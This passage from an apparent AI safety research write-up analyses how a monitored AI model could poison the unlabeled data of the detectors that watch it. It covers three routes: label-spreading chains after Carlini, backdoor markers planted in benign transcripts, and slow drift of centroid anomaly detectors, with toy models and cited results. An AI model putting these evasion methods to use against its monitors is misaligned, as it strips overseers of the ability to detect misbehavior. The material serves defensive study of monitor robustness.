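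*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) proves that self-training with consistency regularization can reach high accuracy if each class satisfies a condition called expansion. Roughly, every part of a class must have neighbors elsewhere in the same class, so a correct label can keep spreading. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) points out that the guarantee also requires the classes to be well separated. If unlabeled examples fill the gap between two classes, a label can spread from one class into the other.

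Carlini's attacker fills that gap on purpose. The attacker picks a target image $x^*$, a wrong label for it, and a source image $x'$ from the seed set to which that label truly belongs. The attacker then adds a series of blends to the unlabeled pool:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The blend is the source image at $\alpha = 0$ and the target image at $\alpha = 1$. Carlini recorded the classifier's predictions throughout one training run. At the start, the classifier gave every image in the chain a 10% probability of having the attacker's label, as expected with ten classes. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), it had begun to classify the source image correctly. It then gave the same label to the blends in order, and began to give it to the target around epoch 80. Carlini's main defense checks the training record for this one-after-another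 pattern.

### Bridges between clusters

The idea is older than FixMatch. Clustering algorithms group similar examples without using labels, and an attacker can make them merge two groups by adding points between them. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) credits Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the first of these "bridging" attacks.

Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, tried this on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by what they do. They set it to use single-linkage clustering, which measures the distance between two groups by their closest pair of members and merges groups that are closer than a cutoff. One well-placed point can therefore join two large groups. The simulated attacker knew the data, the algorithm and its settings. When 2% of the samples were poisoned,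 the number of groups fell from 40 to 5, and at 5% only one group remained. Randomly generated programs had no effect, because each landed far from everything else and formed its own group.

On a newer collection of malware, the attack stalled before merging everything. Malheur recorded only whether each type of action occurred in a program, and to keep the program working, the attacker could add actions but not remove them. With these limits, the best available midpoint between two programs is sometimes further from both programs than the two are from each other. Text is also made of discrete pieces, so a similar restriction may apply.

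### A toy example on a line

Suppose every transcript has a position on a line from 0 to 10, and transcripts close together look alike to the detector. The seed set contains one benign example at 0 and one example of misbehavior at 10. The unlabeled pool contains three examples of misbehavior, at 9.25, 8.5 and 7, and the one at 7 is the case of interest.

Labels spread in rounds. In each round, an unlabeled point takes the label of any labeled point within a distance of 1, and then keeps it. If a point still has no label when the spreading stops, it gets the label of the nearest labeled point.

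With only these points, "misbehavior" spreads from 10 to 9.25 and then to 8.5. The case at 7 is 1.5 away from 8.5, which is too far for the label to spread, but 8.5 is still its nearest labeled neighbor, so the detector flags it correctly.

With unlabeled fillers added at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the "benign" label spreads by one filler per round and reaches the case at 7 in the seventh round. The detector then passes the case, even though the seed set contains no errors.

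Removing the filler at 4 leaves a gap of 2, so "benign" stops at 3. One trusted misbehavior label at 6.5 also protects the case, even with all six fillers present. That label reaches 6 and 7 in the first round, then spreads to 5 and 4 and meets "benign" spreading from the other direction. Another unlabeled case of misbehavior at 7.75 would also be enough, because it would connect 7 to 8.5 and the correct label would arrive in the fourth round. But a trusted misbehavior label at 9.5 would not help, because it lies on the wrong side of the gap.

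A sharp cutoff at 1 is crude. Label propagation, an established method that Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, study, uses connections that fade with distance instead. It chooses the scores $\hat{y}_i$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j)^2, \qquad S_{ij} = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2},$$

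while trusted labels stay fixed, here at 0 for benign and 1 for misbehavior. Two points close together have a large $S_{ij}$, so a difference between their scores is costly. The table compares both methods on the toy data, with $\gamma = 2$ and an alarm threshold of 0.5.

| Added to the original points | Verdict at 7, spreading in rounds | Score at 7, label propagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Misbehavior | 1.00 |
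| Fillers at 1 to 6 | Benign | 0.35 |
| Fillers at 1 to 6, except 4 | Misbehavior | 0.97 |
| Fillers at 1 to 6, trusted misbehavior at 6.5 | Misbehavior | 0.99 |
| Fillers at 1 to 6, unlabeled misbehavior at 7.75 | Misbehavior | 0.82 |

The result depends on how far labels can spread. With $\gamma = 1$, connections across wide gaps are stronger, so the score at 7 with all six fillers rises to about 0.6, and the detector would flag the case again.

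One wrong label could cause the detector to miss similar misbehavior too. If the pool also held misbehavior at 7.2 and 7.4, those cases would take the label "benign" from the one at 7, and the detector would miss all three. Carlini measured only whether the chosen target changed class, so the image experiments do not show how far such an error spreads to similar inputs.

### Success rates on three image datasets

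Carlini tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and on STL-10, whose 100,000 unlabeled images come from a slightly different distribution than its 1,000 labeled ones. The main tests used FixMatch and two similar methods, MixMatch and UDA, which also train on labels they guess. An attempt succeeded if the trained classifier gave the target the label the attacker wanted.

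The table shows successes out of eight attempts at poisoning shares of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the unlabeled pool, in that order.

| Learning method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixMatch | 5, 6, 8 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 6, 7 |
| UDA | 5, 7, 8 | 5, 5, 6 | Not tested |
| FixMatch | 7, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 8 |

The attack succeeds 67% of the time on average when 0.1% of the unlabeled data is poisoned, which is about 50 images on CIFAR-10, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. For comparison, Carlini cites a leading attack on ordinary supervised training that uses only correctly labeled images and has to modify 1% of the data. The poisoned classifiers kept their normal accuracy on other images, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

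Each cell has only eight attempts, so five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%. One setting (MixMatch on SVHN with 40 labels and a 0.1% share) appears in two of Carlini's tables, with four successes in one and six in the other. The averages vary less, but Carlini reused the same image pairs across cells, so the averages cover fewer distinct images than they would if each attempt used a new pair. The samples were small because training was slow, with a single FixMatch run on STL-10 taking more than five days.

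A larger experiment used FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with every combination of 40 source images and 40 targets, which meant training 1,600 classifiers. To save compute, Carlini halved the unlabeled pool and cut training to a quarter of the usual length. The attack succeeded 51% of the time, ranging from about 85% when the attacker wanted the label "bird" or "cat" to 25% for "horse". Some source images worked on almost any target and others on hardly any. Carlini found no way to predict which sources would work except by training more classifiers, which a monitored model usually cannot do.

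### Accurate methods were easier to poison

Carlini also attacked four older learning methods (Pseudo Labels, Pi Model, Mean Teacher and Virtual Adversarial Training), though only on CIFAR-10. With 250 labels and 0.2% of the unlabeled data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newer methods and rarely against the older ones. The older methods reached at most about 60% accuracy.

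Because the older methods could not be made more accurate, Carlini reduced the newer ones' accuracy to between 70% and 80% by using a smaller network and fewer training steps. Across all these runs, the attack's success rate rose with accuracy. Carlini attributes this to better methods extracting more from unlabeled data, including whatever an attacker has put there. If this is right, progress in semi-supervised learning will not fix the problem and may make it worse.

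Training time may explain part of the pattern. A label needs many epochs to spread along a whole chain, and the weakened classifiers had fewer training steps. The 1,600-run experiment also had a lower success rate with shorter training, although its chains contained half as many images. Carlini also considers whether the attack suits newer methods because it was mostly developed on them, but thinks this is unlikely for such a simple attack.

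Raising accuracy by adding labels made the attack succeed less often. At a 0.1% share, it succeeded in 35 of 48 attempts with 40 labels, 30 with 250, and 26 with 4,000. A better learning method makes more use of guessed labels, while more trusted labels leave less to guess. Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit in label propagation, where correct labels elsewhere can partly make up for a few bad ones.

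Most of Carlini's improvement came from MixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-10, where the attack's combined successes fell from 10 in 16 to 3. Against FixMatch, the attack succeeded 14 times in 16 with both 40 and 4,000 labels. This may be because labels on randomly chosen examples do little unless some fall near the chain. In the toy example, a trusted label at 6.5 stops the chain, but one at 9.5 does not.

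Some evidence supports choosing which examples to label by their position. In *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2020) looked for the labeled examples that most affect the labels of others, on image and text problems. Making sure that the most influential labels were correct cut the error rate by more than half on average, while labeling the same number of additional examples cut it by less than 15%. Their attacker had flipped labels in the seed set, so part of the larger gain came from reversing that damage. In a misbehavior detector, the seed labels may all be correct but poorly positioned.

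### An unknown seed set and a known detector

The main attack starts from an example in the seed set, and a monitored model would not normally know which examples are in that set. Carlini therefore tried using a chain of blended images to join the target to an image outside the seed set. Both ends of the chain got the same label, but it was usually neither the source's class nor the target's. By chance, a blend in the middle had passed the confidence threshold as a third class, and its label had spread in both directions.

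Carlini then added chains from the source to other images to stabilize the source's label. With these chains, 17 of 48 attempts succeeded at a 0.5% share and 24 of 48 at 1%. Not knowing the seed set made the attack much less effective, since even ten times the original share produced a lower success rate. However, every attempt gave the target a wrong label, though not always the intended one.

If a detector's only labels are "benign" and "misbehavior", a confident label given by chance to a transcript in the middle of a chain would cause either the error the attacker wanted or a false alarm on the benign transcript at the other end. The 50% figure therefore cannot be carried over directly, and nobody knows how often each outcome would occur.

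Attacks are easier when a developer updates an existing classifier instead of training a new one. Carlini trained a classifier on half of the unlabeled pool and gave its weights to the attacker, who searched for an example very close to the target that the classifier already got wrong, so the chain from that example to the target was short. After Carlini resumed training on the second half, with poisoned examples at a 0.1% share, the target changed class quickly in 8 of 10 trials. That success rate is no higher than the main attack's seven in eight against FixMatch, but the chain was shorter and the target changed class faster.

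Detectors that a developer refines every week on new transcripts resemble this setup, but they would not ordinarily share their weights with the monitored model. Whether an attacker has that access can matter a lot. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, reviewed attacks on classifiers that update themselves on unlabeled data while in use. They argue that earlier work may have overstated the danger by giving attackers too much knowledge, and in their benchmarks they found the updating methods "more robust than previously believed". They also developed a more realistic attack that still works, so attackers with less knowledge can still pose a risk.

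### Chains that stop partway

Some of Carlini's attacks failed because the attacker's label spread from the source along only part of the chain, sometimes as far as $\alpha = 0.9$, and never reached the target. After a certain point in training, the classifier's predictions stopped changing, and Carlini could not explain why.

The attack's success depended partly on how the blends were spaced between the source and the target. Carlini compared eleven spacings of the same number of blends. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and a 0.1% share, the worst spacing succeeded in none of eight attempts and the best in seven. The worst put too few images near the target, so the wrong label spread close to the target but didn't reach it. With a 0.5% share, all eleven succeeded at least six times. Carlini used the best spacing in the other experiments, including the FixMatch result on CIFAR-10 at 0.1%, so that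 result comes from the same setting used to tune the attack.

These results suggest that a monitored model, which supplies a large share of the pool but has little control over each example, can partly make up for poor placement with quantity. But they cover only a fivefold increase and chains already aimed at a target.

Several attempts to improve the attack also failed. For a fixed number of poisoned images, one chain always did better than several chains from different sources. Adding random noise to the blends did not help, and larger amounts made the attack less effective. Searching for the best position of each image separately did not work because the effect of one image depended on which others were present. Letting the attacker add one correctly labeled image to the seed set was no better than picking a good source. The attack seems to need its poisoned examples concentrated in one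 chain, which is difficult for many separate runs to arrange if they cannot communicate.

### Do language-model outputs form chains?

No one appears to have repeated Carlini's attack with text or newer learning methods. Recent work on poisoned unlabeled data has mostly studied other problems. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), for example, defends semi-supervised image classifiers against backdoors. Like Carlini, it assumes that the attacker can alter the unlabeled pool but not the labels.

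The closest test on text involves contamination without an attacker. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) trained classifiers on news articles while adding unlabeled articles from categories absent from the labeled data. The methods included FixMatch and two of its successors, FlexMatch and SoftMatch. Accuracy varied widely but did not consistently decline. FixMatch scored 85.2% with no contamination and 90.3% at the highest level, while plain pseudo-labeling fell from 96.0% to 86.8%. Stray articles do not form a chain between two chosen examples, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of a deliberate one. The test also measured overall accuracy, which Carlini's attack leaves intact.

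Safety data contains intermediate cases. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and when they disagreed, they usually chose adjacent points. The prompts came from a strong safety classifier's mistakes, so they included more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) lists model responses that language-model annotators disagreed on, including slightly unethical answers and answers that look like refusals but comply.

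Examples ordered by harmfulness form a chain only if the detector represents each one as close enough to the next for a label to pass between them. Two transcripts that people would rate as equally borderline might be far apart in the detector's representation because one concerns tax records and the other a software bug. An attacker can blend two images in any proportion, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that small changes that preserve meaning are harder to design in language.

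The attack can also work with intermediate images that look more natural than blends, at least where a generator can produce a smooth series of them. Carlini made such images with a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that can vary what a picture shows instead of overlaying two pictures. At a 1% share, the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials.

The evidence on smoothness in language models is mixed. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) gave models numerical inputs halfway between the representations of two words and found that the models treated these as meaningful. For example, Llama 3 treated the point halfway between "apples" and "bananas" as a green fruit. But no text corresponds to such a point. An activation probe may be able to score every position between two transcripts while the monitored model can reach only some of them, as with the malware that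 had no usable midpoint.

Liu and colleagues offer limited evidence that text is harder to poison than images. Unlike Carlini, they flipped trusted labels, and they tested this attack on news articles and handwritten digits. With 1,000 labels, raising the error rate to around 50% took about 30 flips on the articles but only 5 on the digits. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the gap may not be due to language.

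Modern detectors also start with more knowledge than Carlini's classifiers, which began with random guesses and learned from as few as 40 labels. A detector built on a pretrained language model may recognize the target as misbehavior from the start. Its confident, correct pseudo-label would then act like the trusted label at 6.5 and spread back along the chain. This protection is probably strongest for familiar kinds of misbehavior, because the detector's initial guess about a kind it has never seen may be uncertain or wrong.

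A label can spread along a chain of examples when a detector trains on its own guesses, as in Piet and colleagues' weekly self-training, but not when a judge labels each passage separately, as in Alfano and colleagues' pipeline.

Chains could also form by accident. Ordinary transcripts may range, without a clear gap, from a slightly generous progress report to an outright false one. If the toy pool had an example at every whole number from 1 to 9, the labels spreading from 0 and 10 would meet at 5, wherever the true boundary was. Adding a trusted benign example at 4 would move the meeting point to 7. Detectors usually have many more benign labels than harmful ones, and *SemiScope* (2026), a study of semi-supervised learning for security tasks, warns that ambiguous examples tend to go to the majority class. A few trusted labels on borderline misconduct would therefore probably help more than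 the same number on obvious cases.

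## A marker in benign examples becomes a sign of benign behavior

Carlini's attack gives one chosen image a wrong label. A backdoor can affect any number of inputs, and an attacker can plant one through the unlabeled pool without causing any wrong labels in training. The attacker adds the same marker to ordinary examples of one class and puts them in the pool. The classifier gives them the correct pseudo-label based on their content, then trains on them. These examples share both a label and a marker, and the marker is usually easier to learn than the varied features that define the class. When an input from another class later carries the marker, the classifier gives it the label of the marked examples.

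An attacker trying to evade a misbehavior detector would target the "benign" class. Every poisoned transcript can itself be harmless, so a person who checked it would agree with the detector's label.

### Results on four image datasets

*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023) showed that this works on images. The attacker can only add images to the unlabeled pool, and knows the classes and the learning method but not the labeled images or the classifier's architecture. The marker was a faint grid over the whole image. The table gives the attack success rate on marked test images from other classes.

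| Learning method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | Not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | Not tested |

Success exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations. Poisoned images made up 0.2% of the training data, or 100 to 200 images, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where they made up 0.1%. Accuracy on unmarked images never fell by more than 1.5 points and sometimes rose. The CIFAR-100 figures come from single runs, and the others are medians of three or five runs.

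Shejwalkar and colleagues also recorded FixMatch's pseudo-labels during training. FixMatch gave more and more of the poisoned images the attacker's class as their label, and the attack success rate rose after a delay. The classifier thus first learned the class from clean examples and then learned to associate the marker with it.

### Why earlier attacks failed

Before this study, DeHiB was the only backdoor attack designed for semi-supervised learning. It marks images from every class and slightly changes their pixels so that a classifier mistakes them for the attacker's class and gives them the intended pseudo-label.

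In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, DeHiB succeeded about 1% of the time against all five learning methods. When the attacker also had the labeled training data, which the original work on DeHiB assumes, success ranged from 11% to 36%. The shifts, crops and color changes that these methods apply during training undo DeHiB's pixel changes, so a marked picture of a dog is labeled "dog" and a marked picture of a truck is labeled "truck". Because the marker appears with many labels, it doesn't predict any of them.

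Narcissus, an attack designed for supervised learning, shows more directly that the label is the obstacle. It adds a fragile pattern to images from the attacker's own class. In supervised training, where the labels come with the data, it succeeded 99.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 with strong alterations. In semi-supervised training on the same dataset, its success rate never exceeded about 2%. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the pattern kept the images from getting the right pseudo-label.

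Small markers failed for a different reason. The images kept their correct labels, but random cropping often cut the marker out, and the attack's success rate stayed between 0% and about 30%. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a marker has to repeat across the whole image, so that any piece left after cropping still works.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, tried a single patch in one corner of images 32 pixels wide. A patch 4 pixels wide succeeded 1.4% of the time, and one 8 pixels wide succeeded 94.5%. They poisoned 1% of the training data, five times the share in the grid experiments, so poisoning more of the data may make up for cropping that sometimes removes the marker.

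### Moderately ambiguous examples worked best

Connor and Emanuele mainly wanted to know which images work best for adding a marker. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 500 marked images, all from the attacker's class. Before adding the marker, they made the images harder to recognize, either by making small adversarial changes to the pixels or by blending in a picture from another class.

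With no such changes, the attack succeeded an average of 73.7% of the time across five target classes, though results varied widely between classes. With moderate pixel changes, the average rose to 93.6% and the differences between classes shrank. With strong changes, the attack failed. Blended images followed the same pattern. The highest average Connor and Emanuele report for any setting is 96.9%.

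In supervised training, the corresponding average success rates were 32.9% for unchanged images and 82.6% for moderately changed ones, and success kept rising as the images became harder to recognize. The collapse is therefore specific to pseudo-labels. The model may label a badly distorted picture of a car "frog" or "ship", which leaves the attacker with the same problem as DeHiB.

A small model of a detector shows why some ambiguity helps and too much hurts. Suppose the detector gives a transcript the probability

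$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(c + w\,m))}$$

of being benign, where $c$ summarizes the real content, $m$ is 1 if the marker is present and 0 if not, and $w$ is the weight the detector has learned for the marker. It starts at zero. Under FixMatch, if the lightly altered version of a transcript gets the pseudo-label "benign", a training step pushes $w$ up in proportion to $1-p$, the doubt that remains about the heavily altered version. If the pseudo-label is "misbehavior", the step pushes $w$ down in proportion to $p$.

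| Marked transcript | Probability of "benign", lightly altered | Probability of "benign", heavily altered | Pseudo-label | Push on $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly benign | 0.999 | 0.99 | Benign | +0.01 |
| Somewhat ambiguous | 0.97 | 0.70 | Benign | +0.30 |
| Very ambiguous | 0.80 | 0.60 | None | 0 |
| Resembles misbehavior | 0.03 | 0.20 | Misbehavior | −0.20 |

The somewhat ambiguous transcript raises $w$ 30 times as much as the plainly benign one, because its content leaves more for the marker to explain. A transcript that resembles misbehavior works against the attacker.

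The balance shifts once the marker has gained some weight. At $w = 2$, the very ambiguous transcript passes the 0.95 threshold and gets the label "benign". The detector's confidence that the last transcript is misbehavior falls from 0.97 to 0.81, so it no longer gets a label and stops pushing $w$ down. At $w = 7$, a marked record of sabotage whose content alone would give it a 1% chance of being benign gets 92%. Scores for unmarked transcripts do not change at all. (In a real network, features share weights, so other scores may shift a little.)

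Connor and Emanuele observed this kind of tipping point. The attack success rate stayed low for many training steps and then rose quickly. At about the same time, the classifier began giving nearly all the poisoned images the attacker's label, including some it had confidently placed in other classes. In one experiment, replacing 25 of 500 moderately changed images with strongly changed ones made the attack slightly more effective, but replacing 125 made it fail.

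The model also fits some differences between classes. Unchanged images of cars and ships worked poorly as carriers for the marker. Connor and Emanuele suggest that these classes have distinctive features, so the marker helps little in classifying them. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect the same of some classes where their attack reached only about 65% success. Success was also lower for classes that the classifier recognized poorly, since fewer of the poisoned images got the intended label.

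The two studies found different effects from adding more poison. Shejwalkar and colleagues got their best results at poison shares of 0.2% to 0.4%, and success fell at 0.5% because some marked images picked up stray labels. Connor and Emanuele tested shares up to 5%. Their attack failed below 0.6%, then improved and leveled off. The studies used different markers, image changes and numbers of labels, so neither range is a safe guide to how much poison a detector could tolerate.

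### When the marked class is "benign"

DeHiB failed because it could not get the labels it needed. A monitored model would hardly have that problem, because most of its outputs are benign and a working detector already labels them that way. In this respect, a detector is easier to poison than a classifier with ten equally common classes.

However, plainly benign transcripts teach the detector little about a marker, and the somewhat ambiguous ones that work best are harder for the monitored model to produce at will. In the toy model, it takes 30 plainly benign transcripts to have the same initial effect on the detector as one somewhat ambiguous transcript.

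The marker must also be rare in transcripts labeled "misbehavior". In the toy model, each trusted harmful transcript that carries the marker lowers $w$, with a larger effect the more the marker has misled the detector. So if the seed set's harmful examples come from the monitored model, that model's habits of wording and formatting appear in both classes and predict neither. But if the harmful examples come from other models or human-written scripts, while the benign examples come from the monitored model's own deployment traffic, every habit peculiar to that model becomes a sign of benign behavior. The model's real misbehavior would show the same habits, so a backdoor could form without anyone intending it.

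A developer could test for this by having the monitored model and a different model produce the same staged misconduct, then comparing the detector's scores for the two. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a detector refined on unlabeled transcripts.

Unlabeled data can also weaken a false association. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) reports this effect, provided that the unlabeled pool lacks the misleading association and the starting classifier is fairly accurate. In one test where initial accuracy was only 72%, self-training made the classifier worse.

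In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with an image classifier that had learned a backdoor from poisoned labeled data. The backdoor had a 100% success rate. Self-training only on a clean pool of pseudo-labeled images cut that rate to 0.81%, but it stayed at 100% when 10% of the pool carried the marker. The clean pool helped only when the poisoned labeled images were left out of the retraining, which a developer with a small seed set would rarely want to do.

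### Text classifiers and reward models

No one appears to have published a test of this attack on a text classifier that learns from its own pseudo-labels. The closest results are for supervised text classifiers, where the attacker adds a marker to correctly labeled examples.

Attacks that keep the labels correct can need far more poisoned examples than attacks that also change labels. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) needed almost 3,000 correctly labeled examples, about 5% of the training data, to reliably backdoor a movie-review classifier, but fewer than 300 with wrong labels. For a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, 1,500 correctly labeled examples were enough, or 0.4% of a much larger training set. Using examples that a classifier tends to misclassify reduced the number needed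 to as little as a fifth.

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested three datasets and four types of classifier and also found that ambiguous text carries the marker better. Their best results generally came from the examples that a similar classifier was most likely to misclassify. Those examples still count toward the attacker's class when the labels are given, but many would get the wrong pseudo-label and work against the attack, as Connor and Emanuele's strongly changed images did.

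Cropping and noise during training defeated several of the attacks on image classifiers, but plain self-training on text need not alter the examples, so even a small marker would remain intact. The toy model suggests that this advantage is partly offset. Without heavy alterations, the detector is already at least 95% confident in any transcript that passes a 0.95 threshold, so each one increases the marker's weight only slightly.

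When Gupta and Krishna paraphrased the training data, attack success fell from 100% to between 11% and 36%, and accuracy fell by about one to five points. Their marker was a rare inserted word, which a paraphrase easily drops, so paraphrasing may protect less against other markers.

Language-model detectors and judges can learn backdoors when their training labels come from a source other than the model itself. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for a jailbreak detector that developers retrain on newly collected attacks. The detector then missed up to 96% of harmful inputs that carried the marker. In *BadJudge* (2025), a judge model fine-tuned on data that was 1% poisoned gave marked answers the highest score 81.2% of the time. These experiments show that such models can learn a marker, but because neither used pseudo-labels, they don't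 show that a monitored model could teach them one through its unlabeled outputs.

Self-training has spread to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model that repeatedly labels new comparisons between answers and retrains on them, and identifies the spread of label errors as a main challenge. Newer methods try to limit such errors. *PerSPL* (2026) resets the model to random weights before each new round and keeps only confident labels, while *ConsistRM* (2026) uses the labels an example received in earlier rounds. These precautions target wrong or unstable labels, so they would probably not exclude marked benign transcripts, which would get the same correct label in every round.

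### Probes that learn the most prominent feature

Activation probes raise the question of whether a marker stands out in a model's internal states as clearly as a grid does in an image. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found that an irrelevant word can. They studied methods that train probes without labels, including contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and trains a probe $p$ to minimize

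$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Both terms are zero if $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, where $h$ is any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it contains a certain word. The loss was meant to favor only truth, but an arbitrary marker can minimize it equally well, so the probe learns whichever feature is easiest to find.

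Farquhar and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. When they ended each prompt with one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance (50%). Two simpler methods reliably separated the prompts by the added word, and CCS did so in many of its runs. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

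*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reports similar failures with more methods and more realistic features. For example, when the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods tracked political leaning instead. Adding labels from an easier task, which is closer to having a seed set, helped only partly. The methods were also unreliable when nearly all the training examples were benign, as in a detector's pool.

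These probes had few or no relevant labels, and the distracting feature varied across the whole dataset. A detector has the advantage of a seed set, and a planted marker might appear in only a fraction of a percent of the pool. A detector with a firm concept of misconduct may also ignore an arbitrary marker at first. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a language model had to label pairs of poems without knowing that the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than chance, because the word has nothing to do with the model's idea of a good poem. However, that model had no labels linking the word to quality, whereas a marked pool would supply labels linking the marker to benign behavior in every round.

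Backdoors do not require pseudo-labels. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) plants them in self-supervised models, which learn general-purpose representations from unlabeled data before anyone trains a classifier on them. A developer who adapts a detector's underlying model to raw transcripts could therefore introduce a marker before using the seed set. Backdoor Invalidator, the defense in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, addresses the pseudo-label version of the attack.

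## Gradual shifts in what a detector treats as normal

Carlini's chains and the backdoor attacks both work through the labels a detector guesses. An anomaly detector doesn't guess labels, but an attacker can still manipulate it if the developer retrains it on whatever it accepts. The attacker sends examples just inside the edge of the normal region, waits for retraining to move the region toward them, and repeats this until real misbehavior falls inside.

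Developers have good reason to retrain detectors. Network traffic, faces and factory equipment all change over time, and a detector trained only on last year's data raises more and more false alarms. A monitored model also changes whenever its developer releases a new version or gives its agents new tools. Weekly self-training was safe in Piet and colleagues' jailbreak experiment because drift was slow, and a patient attacker would imitate that slow drift.

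### A center and a radius

For one very simple detector, Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move the normal region. Each example is a list of numbers, so it has a position in space. The detector stores the average position of $n$ normal examples, called the center $c$, and flags a new example $x$ if it lies farther from the center than a radius $r$:

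$$\lVert x - c \rVert > r.$$

The normal region is a ball. Several intrusion detection systems have worked this way, and a developer could build a similar misbehavior detector from a model's activations.

When a new example lands inside the ball, the detector treats it as normal and recomputes the center. It ignores examples that land outside. The radius stays fixed, partly because updating it would give attackers a second parameter to poison.

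The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular harmful example, the target, which starts outside the ball. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement $D$, the distance in radii that the center has moved toward the target. If the target is 1.2 radii from the original center, the attacker needs a displacement of 0.2.

They assume that the attacker knows the detector and its training data, and can add examples but not change existing ones. At each step, the attacker's best choice is an example at the edge of the ball, on the line from the center to the target, because the detector would reject anything farther out and anything closer in would move the center less.

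### How memory length changes the cost

Suppose first that the detector keeps every example it has ever accepted. After the attacker's $k$-th addition, the center is an average of $n+k$ examples, so that addition moves it by $1/(n+k)$ of a radius. Each new example counts for less than the one before. After $i$ additions,

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

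The formula implies that the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ examples, a number that grows exponentially with the distance $D$. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph.

A detector with full memory becomes very slow to adapt, however. Once it has averaged a million examples, a real change in normal behavior barely moves it. Most developers would therefore use a fixed window, in which something old leaves whenever something new arrives. The center is then always an average of $n$ examples, every addition moves it by $1/n$ of a radius, and

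$$D = \frac{i}{n}.$$

This holds exactly if the detector subtracts an average example at each step, and on average if it drops a random one. The table shows how many examples the attacker needs when $n = 1{,}000$.

| Displacement, in radii | Full memory | Fixed window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Full memory protects strongly against a distant target but hardly at all against a near one. When the target is near, the attacker adds so few examples that the average still covers roughly $n$ examples, so the two rules behave alike.

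A longer window also increases the effort an attack requires, in direct proportion to its length. Kloft and Laskov tried removing the stored example most similar to the new one, which should keep the window varied, but this did not help. In simulations with 100 stored examples, the displacement still grew linearly, and faster when the examples had more dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the rule was less secure than subtracting an average. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a developer who built a centroid detector on them would have reason to avoid this rule.

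### Ordinary examples pull the center back

So far the attacker has supplied every new example. Now suppose the attacker supplies only a share $v$, and the rest are ordinary examples whose average position is the original center. An attacker's example pushes the center forward by $1/n$ of a radius. An ordinary one pulls it back by $D/n$ on average, so the pull gets stronger the farther the center has moved. The expected change with each new example is

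$$\frac{v-(1-v)D}{n}.$$

The push and the pull balance when this is zero, at

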